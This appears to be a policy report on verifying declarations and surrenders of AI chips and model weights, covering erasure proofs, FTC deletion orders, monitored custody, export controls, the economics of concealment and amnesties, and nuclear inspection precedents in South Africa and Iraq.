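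From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia server unit, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks become much slower as they fill up. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Less than one gigabyte should be left unwiped, since the device needs some software to carry out the wipe. That is too little space for a large model but enough for one with 500 million parameters.

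#### Isolation and scale

The verifier has to wipe every connected device at the same time, because otherwise the owner could move the weights from one to another. In a cluster of thousands of chips, this means stopping all work until the slowest disk is wiped. Other equipment, such as network switches, also has memory, and the engineers haven't yet worked out how to wipe it.

A related problem is that the device could get its answers from another computer. Bursuc and colleagues explain that most earlier methods fail in this case, because they rely on the device being cut off from the outside world during the test. Their own method relies only on the device's connection to any other computer being fairly slow.

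*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven methods on three small devices of the kind found in household electronics. All seven were feasible, but none was best in every setting. They also differ in how much of the memory they provably erase: one guarantees only 1/32 of it, while another guarantees 90% in an example with 8 kilobytes of memory. On the server with 15 terabytes, a 90% guarantee would leave 1.5 terabytes that might not be erased, enough to hold the whole trillion-parameter model.

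Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction. The methods they tested are meant to remove malicious software from a device, and a laboratory with physical access might still be able to recover the old data. If the owner keeps the hardware after surrendering a valuable model, the authority might prefer to destroy the disks.

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the device that took part. An owner who wipes 1,000 machines but keeps one other copy, in a bank vault or on a rented server abroad, still has the model. Erasure proofs are therefore more useful at the start of monitoring than as evidence of surrender. If inspectors wipe a data center and then watch everything that goes in, they have a good idea of which models are there.

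### Court and agency orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models as a penalty for training them on data the companies should not have used.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms built with that information. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years because its system had wrongly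 flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the customers' images and any models derived from them.

In each case the company attested to the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum and WW had 90 days to do so. The FTC could also ask for records and question staff, but the orders didn't require technical proof that any device was empty or a search for other copies.

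Unlike an erasure proof, a sworn statement covers every copy the company controls, wherever it is. If an employee later reveals a hidden copy, the person who signed could be prosecuted. But the statement is still the company's own declaration, and the person who signs it may not know about a copy that an engineer made years earlier. The Rite Aid order also made the company instruct outside firms that had received the images or models to delete them. That could reach copies Rite Aid knew it had passed on, but not copies taken without its knowledge.

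### Keeping weights in monitored custody

Instead of deleting a model, its owner could keep it in a data center where inspectors watch for copies leaving. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor every running copy of a model. It requires close monitoring of the data center and strong security to keep the weights inside.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logging device that would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world, hash everything that passed through, and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator would keep the data itself. Later, the inspector could choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had deleted or altered any of it, the hashes would not match.

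Both sides need to trust this arrangement, so a simple piece of glass splits the light in the cable and sends the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites their technical headers, since either could carry hidden information. It doesn't stop anyone from hiding information in the messages themselves. Cankaya and colleagues leave that to rules on what may leave the data center.

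The operator would have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues note that customers often receive a model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each. A data center sending a million tokens a second would therefore produce about 17 terabytes a day.

If a terabyte of weights left among those 17 terabytes in one day, checking 54 random pieces of the day's traffic would have about a 95% chance of including some of them. Spreading the terabyte over 100 days would make it a much smaller share of each day's traffic, but inspectors who checked 54 pieces every day would have about the same chance of sampling some of it by the end. They would still have to recognize the weights. In Cankaya's broader design, inspectors rerun the recorded jobs to see whether the output matches, so stolen weights should stand out as data that no job explains.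 Cankaya asks other researchers how feasible it is to explain all of a data center's traffic this way, because much of it has nothing to do with running or training models.

Logging can reveal that weights have left, but it can't recover them, and the recipient may have had the model for months by the time an inspector checks the right piece of data. Both designs also depend on physical monitoring of the building, because somebody could carry the weights out on a drive. Neither design was in use when Cankaya and colleagues published theirs in April 2026, and they expected that even a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

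Custody also doesn't rule out copies taken before it began. If a developer trains a model entirely inside a monitored data center, inspectors could be fairly confident that no copies exist elsewhere. But they would have to rely on the developer's old logs and what its staff tell them if the model had already spent a year on ordinary servers.

### Published weights and the withdrawn export control

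Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Removing the file from the publisher's website later does not affect copies that people already have. Download records might identify some of the original recipients, but they could have passed the file on. A register can list a published model and its hash, and an authority can forbid its use, but no one running a surrender scheme could show that they had collected every copy.

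A limited release can also leave a developer unable to recall every copy of its weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum, and they spread through a file-sharing network in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to each other. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall those on people's own computers.

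The United States briefly had an export rule that treated published and unpublished model weights differently. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers haven't published the weights, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the control excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed-weight models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It could also apply to weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology.

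On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A November 2026 rule formally removed the earlier one and, according to Holland & Knight, also dropped the provision on weights produced abroad.

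The control would have been of limited use to a verifier even if BIS had enforced it. License applications would have recorded lawful exports of a few large models, but not copies kept in the United States or exported without a license. Now that the control has been withdrawn, American export rules rely on controlling the hardware.

### Controlling the hardware instead of counting copies

Nobody can count the copies of a model. The main substitute is to control the chips that could run them, since a hidden copy is of little use without suitable hardware.

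The 2,000 chips in the rented hall illustrate the limit. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP for a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights each time. At 40% of full speed, the chips could produce at most:

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 400,000 tokens per second

The real figure could be lower because chips often wait for data from memory, or higher because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Either way, the chips limit output, so an owner with ten hidden copies of the file could produce no more than an owner with one.

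Keeping most chips under control therefore greatly reduces the danger from running thousands of copies at once, for example to automate AI research. It does much less to reduce the danger that a single copy could help somebody make a biological weapon.

A register that covers only chip holdings above a minimum size can miss the few chips needed for one copy of a model. The table compares the approximate memory needed to hold models of different sizes, at one byte per parameter, with the MIRI draft treaty's memory limit of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). The figures exclude the extra memory needed to run the models.

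| Parameters | Size of file | Hardware that could hold it | Above the treaty's memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 125 H100s | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 13 H100s | No |
| 100 billion | 100 gigabytes | 2 H100s | No |
| 20 billion | 20 gigabytes | One 24-gigabyte gaming card | No |
| 4 billion | 4 gigabytes | A recent phone | No |

Someone with a stolen trillion-parameter model could therefore run it on hardware too small for the treaty's register. Lowering the limit to eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory, would close this gap for the one-byte version. But many models still work reasonably well at half a byte per parameter, which would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes, below the new limit.

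#### Chips that refuse to run unregistered models

Controls could also be built into the chips, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on finding them. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would block prohibited work, or slow down unless their licenses were regularly renewed. For example, a chip could check a model's hash against a list of approved hashes before running it. Undeclared weights would then be unusable even on undeclared chips, unless someone got around the check.

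Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips are good enough for this. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security of several leading companies' hardware, and manufacturers often can't fix such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A lock would also let whoever controlled the licenses switch off other countries' computers, which governments might be reluctant to accept.

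#### As models get smaller

Hardware control gets weaker as developers find ways to fit the same abilities into smaller models. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that needs a 10-terabyte model today would fit under the treaty's memory limit in about three years. One that needs a one-terabyte model would fit on a single H100 in four years, on a 24-gigabyte gaming card in six, and on a phone in eight.

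A stolen file doesn't shrink at this rate, because its holder can compress it only so far before it stops working well. Training the smaller model takes chips and can show up in compute accounts. But a law-abiding company might train it and publish the weights, and then nobody who wants that ability needs the stolen file.

Extending the register to gaming cards and phones would mean tracking ordinary people's devices. Shavit's proposal deliberately excludes consumer devices, as do most of the registers described earlier. Hardware control can therefore restrict the newest and largest models for some years after training, but it can't prevent private use once an equally capable model runs on a gaming card, however complete the register of AI chips is.

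## Why holders declare or conceal

The owner of the 2,000 undeclared chips in the rented hall can hand them over or keep them hidden. The better choice depends on what the chips are worth to the owner, how likely inspectors are to find them, and what happens if they do.

Let *V* be the value of the chips to their owner, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. If nobody finds the chips, the owner keeps *V*. If somebody does, the owner loses the chips and pays *F*. On average, hiding them is worth:

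(1 − p)V − pF

A holder who conceals chips or model weights worth *V* keeps them if undetected, but loses them and pays a penalty *F* if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, concealment is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF* on average. Surrender brings a payment *S*, so it is the better choice if *S* is larger than this amount. With a 25% chance of detection and no payment, the penalty has to exceed 3*V* to make surrender the better choice. With the same chance of detection and no penalty, the payment has to exceed 0.75*V*.

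At about $31,000 per H100, the 2,000 chips are worth $62 million. The table shows the conditions under which surrender would be the better choice.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, with no payment | Payment needed, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $558 million | $55.8 million |
| 25% | $186 million | $46.5 million |
| 50% | $62 million | $31 million |
| 80% | $15.5 million | $12.4 million |

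An authority can also combine a payment with a penalty. At a 25% chance of detection, a payment of $31 million reduces the penalty needed from $186 million to $62 million.

An owner's decision depends on how likely they think detection is. Epoch AI's median assumption for the chance of detecting chip smuggling was about 25%, but nobody has measured the rate, and an owner may guess much lower. The formula assumes that an owner who gets caught has gained nothing from the chips. If inspectors take two years to find them, the owner has had two years of use, so the penalty has to be larger than the table shows.

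### Registering costs less than surrendering

An owner who registers chips gets to keep them. If registering costs the owner an amount *c*, in paperwork, lost secrets and worry, it is the better choice when:

c < p(V + F)

If the chance of detection is 25% and there is no penalty, the holder of the 2,000 chips does better by registering them than by concealing them, as long as registering costs less than $15.5 million. Filling in forms costs far less than that.

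The owner's larger concern may be what the government will do with the register. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will use it to confiscate the chips without payment. Registering then has an expected cost of 40% of *V*, compared with only 25% of *V* for hiding the chips, so the owner hides them. With no penalty, such an owner registers only if detection seems more likely than confiscation. A government that wants an accurate register should therefore promise compensation before it asks for declarations.

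### When chips are worth more than their price

A cloud company can replace its chips, so it values them at roughly the market price. A government that wants them for a banned training run may value them far more. If it thinks the 2,000 chips are worth $10 billion to its security and the chance of detection is 25%, either the penalty has to exceed $30 billion or the payment has to exceed $7.5 billion.

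Hidden chips also become more valuable as other holders surrender theirs. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the same point about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons change the balance of power more when nobody else has any.

Fines are also limited as a deterrent, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm with $100 million in assets has no more to fear from a $186 million fine than from a $100 million one, though the threat of prison for its directors could deter it further.

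Payments don't work at all for model weights if the holder can keep a copy. A holder who surrenders one copy and secretly keeps another gets the payment as well as the payoff from hiding:

S + (1 − p)V − pF

A holder who surrenders every copy of the weights gets only the payment, *S*. Someone who surrenders one copy and secretly keeps another gets the same payment, so increasing it doesn't make keeping a copy less attractive. Only a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty can do that.

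### Who comes forward first

A payment attracts the holders who value their chips least. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 chips each, and a government offers $30,000 per chip. If concealed chips have a 25% chance of being detected and there is no penalty, a company accepts if it values its chips at less than $40,000 each. Ninety-five companies value their chips at the market price of $31,000 and accept. The other five want to train a prohibited model and value their chips at $500,000 each, so they refuse.

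The government can report 95% participation after spending $2.85 billion, but the five companies it was most worried about still hold the other 5,000 chips. Those chips could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about six days. Doubling the price would not persuade any of the five to sell. The government would have to offer them more than $375,000 per chip, and paying everyone that much would cost $37.5 billion.

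Tax amnesties have drawn similar groups of people. *An Analysis of Tax Settlement Programs as Amnesties* (2018), a review by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the watchdog inside the US tax agency (the IRS), finds that people who join amnesties tend to have made honest mistakes. In 2003 the IRS offered reduced penalties to people with undeclared offshore accounts, and about 1,326 applied. More than half had already paid their tax and had only failed to file a form about the account. Among those who owed tax, the median debt was $5,400, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service.

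A simpler program for low-risk taxpayers living abroad attracted 8,851 people between 2012 and 2014. The IRS classed 697 of them as high risk and examined their returns, but it left most of those returns unchanged. The average correction was $810.

Evidence from Scandinavia, however, suggests that large holders don't always escape notice. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) combined leaked customer lists from offshore firms with data from tax amnesties. About half of the hidden wealth it identified belonged to the richest 0.01% of households. But that figure includes people whom the leaks exposed as well as people who disclosed their wealth voluntarily.

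*Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality*, a study of a Dutch amnesty, found that the very rich had a much smaller share. One possible explanation it gives is that the wealthiest households used more sophisticated methods, which neither the amnesty nor requests to Swiss banks revealed. The study warns against assuming that undetected evasion follows the same pattern as detected evasion. A verifier could make the same mistake by extrapolating from the chips that owners volunteered.

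### Why silence doesn't give a holder away

If an economic argument about disclosure applied to chips, holders would find them very hard to hide. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes Paul Milgrom's version from 1981. The firm with the best news discloses it. People then assume that a silent firm doesn't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently, according to teaching slides from Duke University (2025).

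Suppose three firms have 0, 1,000 and 2,000 hidden chips, and each can prove how many it has. An inspector who knows nothing else assumes that a silent firm is hiding the average, 1,000, so the firm with none would rather prove it. The average for the two silent firms is then 1,500, so the firm with 1,000 also gains by proving its number. The inspector can then work out that the last firm has 2,000.

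For chips, the first step fails because a firm can prove that it has a chip by producing it, but can't produce anything to prove that it has no others. If an honest firm and a firm with 2,000 hidden chips each show an inspector 10,000 declared ones, the inspector can't tell them apart, and so can't infer anything from other firms' silence.

The argument works better for a firm that wants to look large. A cloud company borrowing against its chips can prove to the bank that it has at least 10,000 by showing them. Under a surrender scheme, it has to convince an inspector that it has at most 10,000, and showing those chips doesn't rule out others it has hidden.

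Taxpayers faced the same difficulty when they had to prove that they hadn't deliberately hidden an account. An IRS committee turned down people who failed to do so, even though, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service says, it is "nearly impossible to prove a negative".

The Duke slides also say the argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the firm has the information. But disclosing chips can be costly, and a colocation operator may not know what chips its tenants have.

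Refusing to answer a narrow question can still count against a holder. For example, the US export rule of November 2026 treats even an inability to give enough information about customers as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### Honest reasons to withhold

Even a law-abiding owner can lose by declaring, so inspectors can't assume that everyone who stays silent is hiding something. Rivals could use a developer's chip count and how the chips are connected to estimate how large a model it is training and when it will finish. A register of where chips are kept would also interest thieves, because 2,000 chips are worth $62 million. If the register covers model weights, thieves might use it to find which computers to attack.

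Customers may have demanded secrecy too. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times, said that Malaysia's first priority should be to give data centers a secure and confidential way to report, so that authorities could identify affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information.

Owners may trust the authority that runs the register but not the other governments that could see its data. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks some people stayed out of the US tax programs because the IRS might pass their financial details to foreign governments, which could endanger their property or physical safety. It suggests that the IRS promise not to share the information, or at least give notice first. A treaty organization could make the same promise to chip owners, but member governments would probably want to see the data themselves.

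The most serious fear is that an enemy would use the register as a list of targets. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Jane Vaynman, notes that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal military targets. An AI register would show which buildings to bomb first to destroy most of a country's computing capacity.

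Governments have accepted risks like this before. Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A register would reveal little about the location of a 100-megawatt data center, which anyone can see in satellite images. It would reveal much more about small sites, so their owners would lose the most secrecy.

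### The tension between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but the same monitoring can give the other side a military advantage. They express the first requirement in a formula. Leaving out their adjustment for delay, a country complies if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, *G* is the value of success, and *k* is the cost of trying. *R* is the reward for complying, which the country loses if its cheating is discovered. The cheating is discovered either because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or because monitors detect it first, with probability τ.

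Suppose the effort costs $2 billion and has a 10% chance of success, success would be worth $100 billion, and the reward for complying is $20 billion. Before counting any loss of the reward, the effort's expected net gain is $8 billion, so monitors need at least a 33% chance of detecting the effort to deter it. If success would be worth $200 billion, they need an 89% chance.

The second requirement limits how much monitoring the country can safely allow. Suppose it could accept enough inspections to give a 60% chance of detection, but more than that would expose it to attack. An agreement is then possible in the $100 billion case but not in the $200 billion case. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring carried no security risk, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that worked.

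Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. If a company or government keeps an inspector out of a building, the inspector should therefore be more suspicious, but can't conclude that the building contains undeclared chips.

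The severity of the tension depends on what other secrets are at the site. Inspecting a commercial data center in a country with a free press reveals little of military use, while inspecting an intelligence agency's data center could reveal a great deal. AI chips make the tension harder to resolve because the same chips can do civilian and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

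Testing whether a declaration is complete is usually more intrusive than testing whether it is correct. Inspectors need access only to declared data centers to check the declared chips, but they might need to enter almost any warehouse, office or military base to rule out hidden groups of 1,000 chips.

#### Checks that protect secrets

Engineers are trying to ease the tension by designing checks that reveal only what an inspector needs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) calls this approach structured transparency. The two sides agree on a narrow claim, for example that a group of chips is running existing models and not training new ones. The inspector then tests that claim without seeing model weights, training data or customers' data.

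*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes putting special hardware in each data center to record what the chips do. A separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze sensitive records without revealing them to either side. The report concludes that governments can't yet verify rules on data center computing this way, but could after five years of serious effort.

Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. Its results should be more informative than the companies' descriptions of their own work.

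A register could also keep some of its contents secret. For each site, the owner could submit a hash of the address, the chip count and a long random number, which would prevent anyone from guessing the contents. Inspectors would choose some entries, and the owner would reveal only those. A thief who stole the register would learn nothing about the other sites, and the owner couldn't alter an entry without changing its hash.

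These designs test claims only about declared chips, but they could still make a register more complete, because owners have less reason to hide chips if declaring them reveals less.

### What different holders stand to gain and lose

**States.** A government may value hidden chips for its security, and courts can't fine it as they can a company. It may also be lenient with the companies it is supposed to inspect. In Malaysia, data centers accounted for 35.2% of the investment approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times, so strict disclosure rules could be expensive for the government. Even governments that expect deception sometimes reach agreements. Vaynman argues in a recent book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead them to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

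**AI developers.** A developer has reasons to conceal, because it has trade secrets to protect and may want extra computing capacity to stay ahead. It also has a reason to declare, because it gains from a register that shows its rivals are obeying the same limits. In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. Many developers rent their chips, so they can declare what they use but may not know the serial numbers.

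Cloud firms know who pays for their chips, but they may lose customers by naming them. In November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A company close to that threshold has a reason to misdescribe a customer. Declaring may also expose past violations, because BIS now says that some rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023. A company that rented out chips in good faith in 2024 could give BIS evidence against itself by declaring them.

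A colocation operator earns rent for space and power, so it gains much less from hidden chips than their owner does. But it could lose a tenant by asking too many questions. If the law punishes the operator for every error in a list of equipment it has no right to inspect, it may prefer to know as little as possible. It would be more useful to require the operator to report what it can measure, such as the power it supplies to each tenant.

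**Resellers.** A reseller doesn't keep the chips, so it can't surrender them, and it gains only its profit from a secret sale. If it makes a 10% profit on 2,000 H100s, it gains $6.2 million. At a 25% chance of detection, a penalty above $18.6 million should deter it. That is a tenth of the penalty needed to deter the owner. But the penalty is hard to collect, because a small trading company can close and reopen under another name.

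### Amnesties

An amnesty lets holders correct a declaration for a limited period with little or no penalty. It works best just before detection becomes more likely. If holders expect the chance of detection to rise from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter hiding falls from nine times *V* to *V*. For chips, a good time would be shortly before manufacturers give inspectors lists of serial numbers.

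In 2009 the US government offered reduced penalties to people who declared hidden offshore accounts, while stepping up enforcement by pursuing the Swiss bank UBS for the names of its American customers. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2019) found that about 90,000 people reported a foreign account for the first time that year, compared with about 40,000 a year before. The roughly 50,000 extra people disclosed about $100 billion.

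Only about 15,000 of the 90,000 joined the amnesty. The other 35,000 or so extra people started reporting their accounts without admitting they had hidden them. People with Swiss accounts, where the risk of detection had risen most, were more likely to use the amnesty.

The $100 billion was a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion that American households held offshore, although some of the $1 trillion was presumably already declared. Johannesen and colleagues cite other research suggesting that some evaders moved their money to less cooperative countries or hid it behind shell companies. Chip owners could respond to stronger enforcement in the same ways.

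People who came forward mostly stayed honest. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues found in *Tax evasion and tax avoidance* that taxes paid by wealthy Norwegians rose 30% when they disclosed hidden assets and remained higher afterward. In the Dutch study, participants' reported wealth rose by about 60%, and the increase lasted.

All of this evidence is about registration rather than surrender, because the taxpayers kept most of their money. People would probably be less willing to disclose an asset if they had to give it up.

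#### Getting the terms right

The IRS's 2009 disclosure program charged 20% of the highest account balance, on top of the unpaid tax and another penalty. By 2012 the charge had risen to 27.5%. In 2015 the IRS told its examiners that people caught deliberately hiding accounts should usually pay no more than 50%. If only those last two percentages mattered, coming forward was cheaper when the chance of detection was above 55% (27.5 ÷ 50). The threat of prison was a further reason to come forward, but applications still fell to 600 in 2017.

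The IRS's 2009 disclosure program was hardest on people with small accounts. Their median penalty was nearly six times the tax they had failed to pay, compared with about three times for people with the largest accounts, according to International Adviser, a financial news site. The IRS later offered better terms to people who had made honest mistakes but refused refunds to those who had already signed agreements, so people who waited did better than people who came forward early. A chip authority could avoid this by promising early declarants any better terms it offers later.

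The authority might also accept corrections from owners who, like the 35,000 taxpayers, don't admit to past concealment. It would learn less about who had cheated, but the register would be more complete.

### Payments and other benefits

A buyback must pay enough to make surrendering a chip better than hiding it, but a single price for every chip mostly attracts old or broken ones. At $10,000 per chip, with a 25% chance of detection and no penalty beyond losing the chip, owners would surrender only chips they valued at less than about $13,300. Firearm buybacks can attract unwanted guns for the same reason. Paying according to each chip's capacity would help, but owners who wanted the chips for a prohibited use would still refuse.

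Owners could also use the money to buy replacements, so a buyback needs controls on new sales. Otherwise, the government may end up paying for upgrades. If owners expect the buyback price to rise, they will wait, just as taxpayers gained by waiting for better terms.

An authority can instead give registered owners something they want, such as permission to buy new chips. This works well for getting companies to join the register but much less well for getting them to declare everything. Suppose the permission is worth $100 million to a company that has 10,000 chips and would have to surrender another 2,000 if it declared them. If it stays out of the register, it loses the full $100 million. If it joins but hides the 2,000 chips, it loses the permission only if somebody finds them, so the expected loss is $25 million. The company therefore joins and hides the chips, because hiding them still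 gains it an expected $46.5 million.

The benefit would have to be worth more than $186 million to change that decision, the same as the penalty in the first table. It also has no effect on owners who don't plan to buy more chips or who buy them from smugglers.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

A single employee can greatly increase the chance of detection. The UBS case began when Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee, revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax. The US government then demanded details of 52,000 customers, and UBS eventually handed over 4,450 names. The case doesn't show how many more insiders would come forward for a reward.

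Suppose 20 people know about the rented hall, and a reward doubles each person's chance of reporting it in a year from 1% to 2%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it rises from 18% to 33%, and the penalty needed to deter the owner falls from about 4.5*V* to 2*V*. If two people know about a hidden copy of model weights, the same reward raises the chance only from 2% to 4%.

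A reward also makes it more expensive for the owner to buy people's silence. If the reward were 10% of the value of the 2,000 chips, each of the 20 people could collect $6.2 million. Matching that offer for all of them would cost the owner $124 million, twice the chips' market value. But money may not persuade people whose government would imprison them or threaten their families, so rewards are probably least effective where the government is hiding the chips.

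### Penalties for false declarations

A penalty has to distinguish lies from mistakes. At the failure rate given earlier, an honest company with 100,000 chips could have 225 broken ones still on its list when its six-monthly update is due. If the authority charged $31,000 for each mismatch, the company would owe about $7 million, and it might choose not to join a voluntary scheme on those terms.

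It is better to let owners correct mistakes without penalty before an inspector finds them, and to keep the large penalties for deliberate omissions. Proving that an omission was deliberate can be difficult, though. An owner who fails to declare 20 chips in a large data center can easily explain it as a clerical error, but that explanation is hard to believe for 2,000 chips at a separate address under another company's name.

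Penalties for governments have to come from other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its export rule. BIS may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). That threat is serious for a country like Malaysia, whose data centers need American chips, but much weaker for China, which already can't legally buy the most advanced ones.

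## How complete earlier declarations and surrenders proved to be

In four earlier cases, the authorities could check what holders had declared or handed in much more easily than they could find out what was missing. Inspectors had to account for nuclear programs in South Africa and Iraq and for chemical weapons in Syria, and police in New Zealand had to collect newly banned guns.

### South Africa

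South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material that October. The inventory included highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, but South Africa didn't disclose that it had built six nuclear weapons and most of a seventh. It had secretly dismantled them, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. The agreement covered nuclear material, not past weapons work, so South Africa could leave the weapons out without breaking it. Waldo Stumpf, the corporation's chief executive, later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

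#### Reconstructing past production

The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. Inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants could have made since the 1970s, and used a material balance for uranium-235, the form of uranium that enrichment concentrates:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + in depleted uranium + losses

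If a plant had made more enriched uranium than South Africa declared, the right-hand side would be too small.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the records behind the calculation. The corporation first offered operating records from its pilot enrichment plant, where it had made the bomb material. The inspectors thought these insufficient and also obtained accounting records, records of transfers between plants, and figures for electricity consumption since 1980. The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many of the records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors checked some of them at random and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. They also analyzed samples of the uranium.

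Most of this evidence came from South Africa itself. It was still useful because staff had kept the records over 15 years for other purposes, and a false production figure would have had to match the electricity use, the feed and the product registers. Shipping documents for imported uranium would have been a more independent check, but South Africa withheld them to keep its suppliers' names confidential.

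The balances showed apparent discrepancies at both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made fuel for power stations. The IAEA's public reports don't give the size of either discrepancy, but they do give a likely cause, which is that the pilot plant's managers had not measured its depleted uranium carefully because it was worth so little. If a plant left behind 300 tonnes of depleted uranium, for example, and its estimate of the uranium-235 content was off by only 0.01 percentage points, the balance would be wrong by 30 kilograms, more than the significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

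In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. It then made four more visits and looked more closely at the pilot plant's shutdowns. The agency's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says the discrepancy at that plant had shrunk substantially, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. After 22 missions and more than 150 inspections in under two years, inspectors had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant.

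#### What the first inspections missed

The 1992 inspectors asked to visit Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, after receiving information about it. They saw a metal building with a concrete floor, took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had never tested a nuclear device there, but it had dug two shafts at the site for such tests in the 1970s. Officials also told the inspectors about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay, but didn't say that the reactor was to be capable of making plutonium and tritium for weapons.

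President de Klerk revealed the weapons program on March 24, 1993, the day after his government finished destroying the program's documents. Enough records survived for the IAEA to match the uranium in the dismantled weapons with the corporation's accounts, but nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used. For the weapons' other parts, inspectors had logbooks, brief handwritten lists of what had been dismantled, and some damaged components.

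Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on his part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya. He writes that the IAEA could verify the nuclear material well but needed outside experts to verify that the weapons had been destroyed. His first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it thoroughly. Preserving evidence can conflict with security, however. The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months because the drawings could have helped someone else build a bomb.

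Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos note in another account how much the work depended on South Africa's help in reaching closed plants and old operating records. The government let inspectors visit every place they asked to see and gave them a standing invitation to return.

### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors didn't have routine access to.

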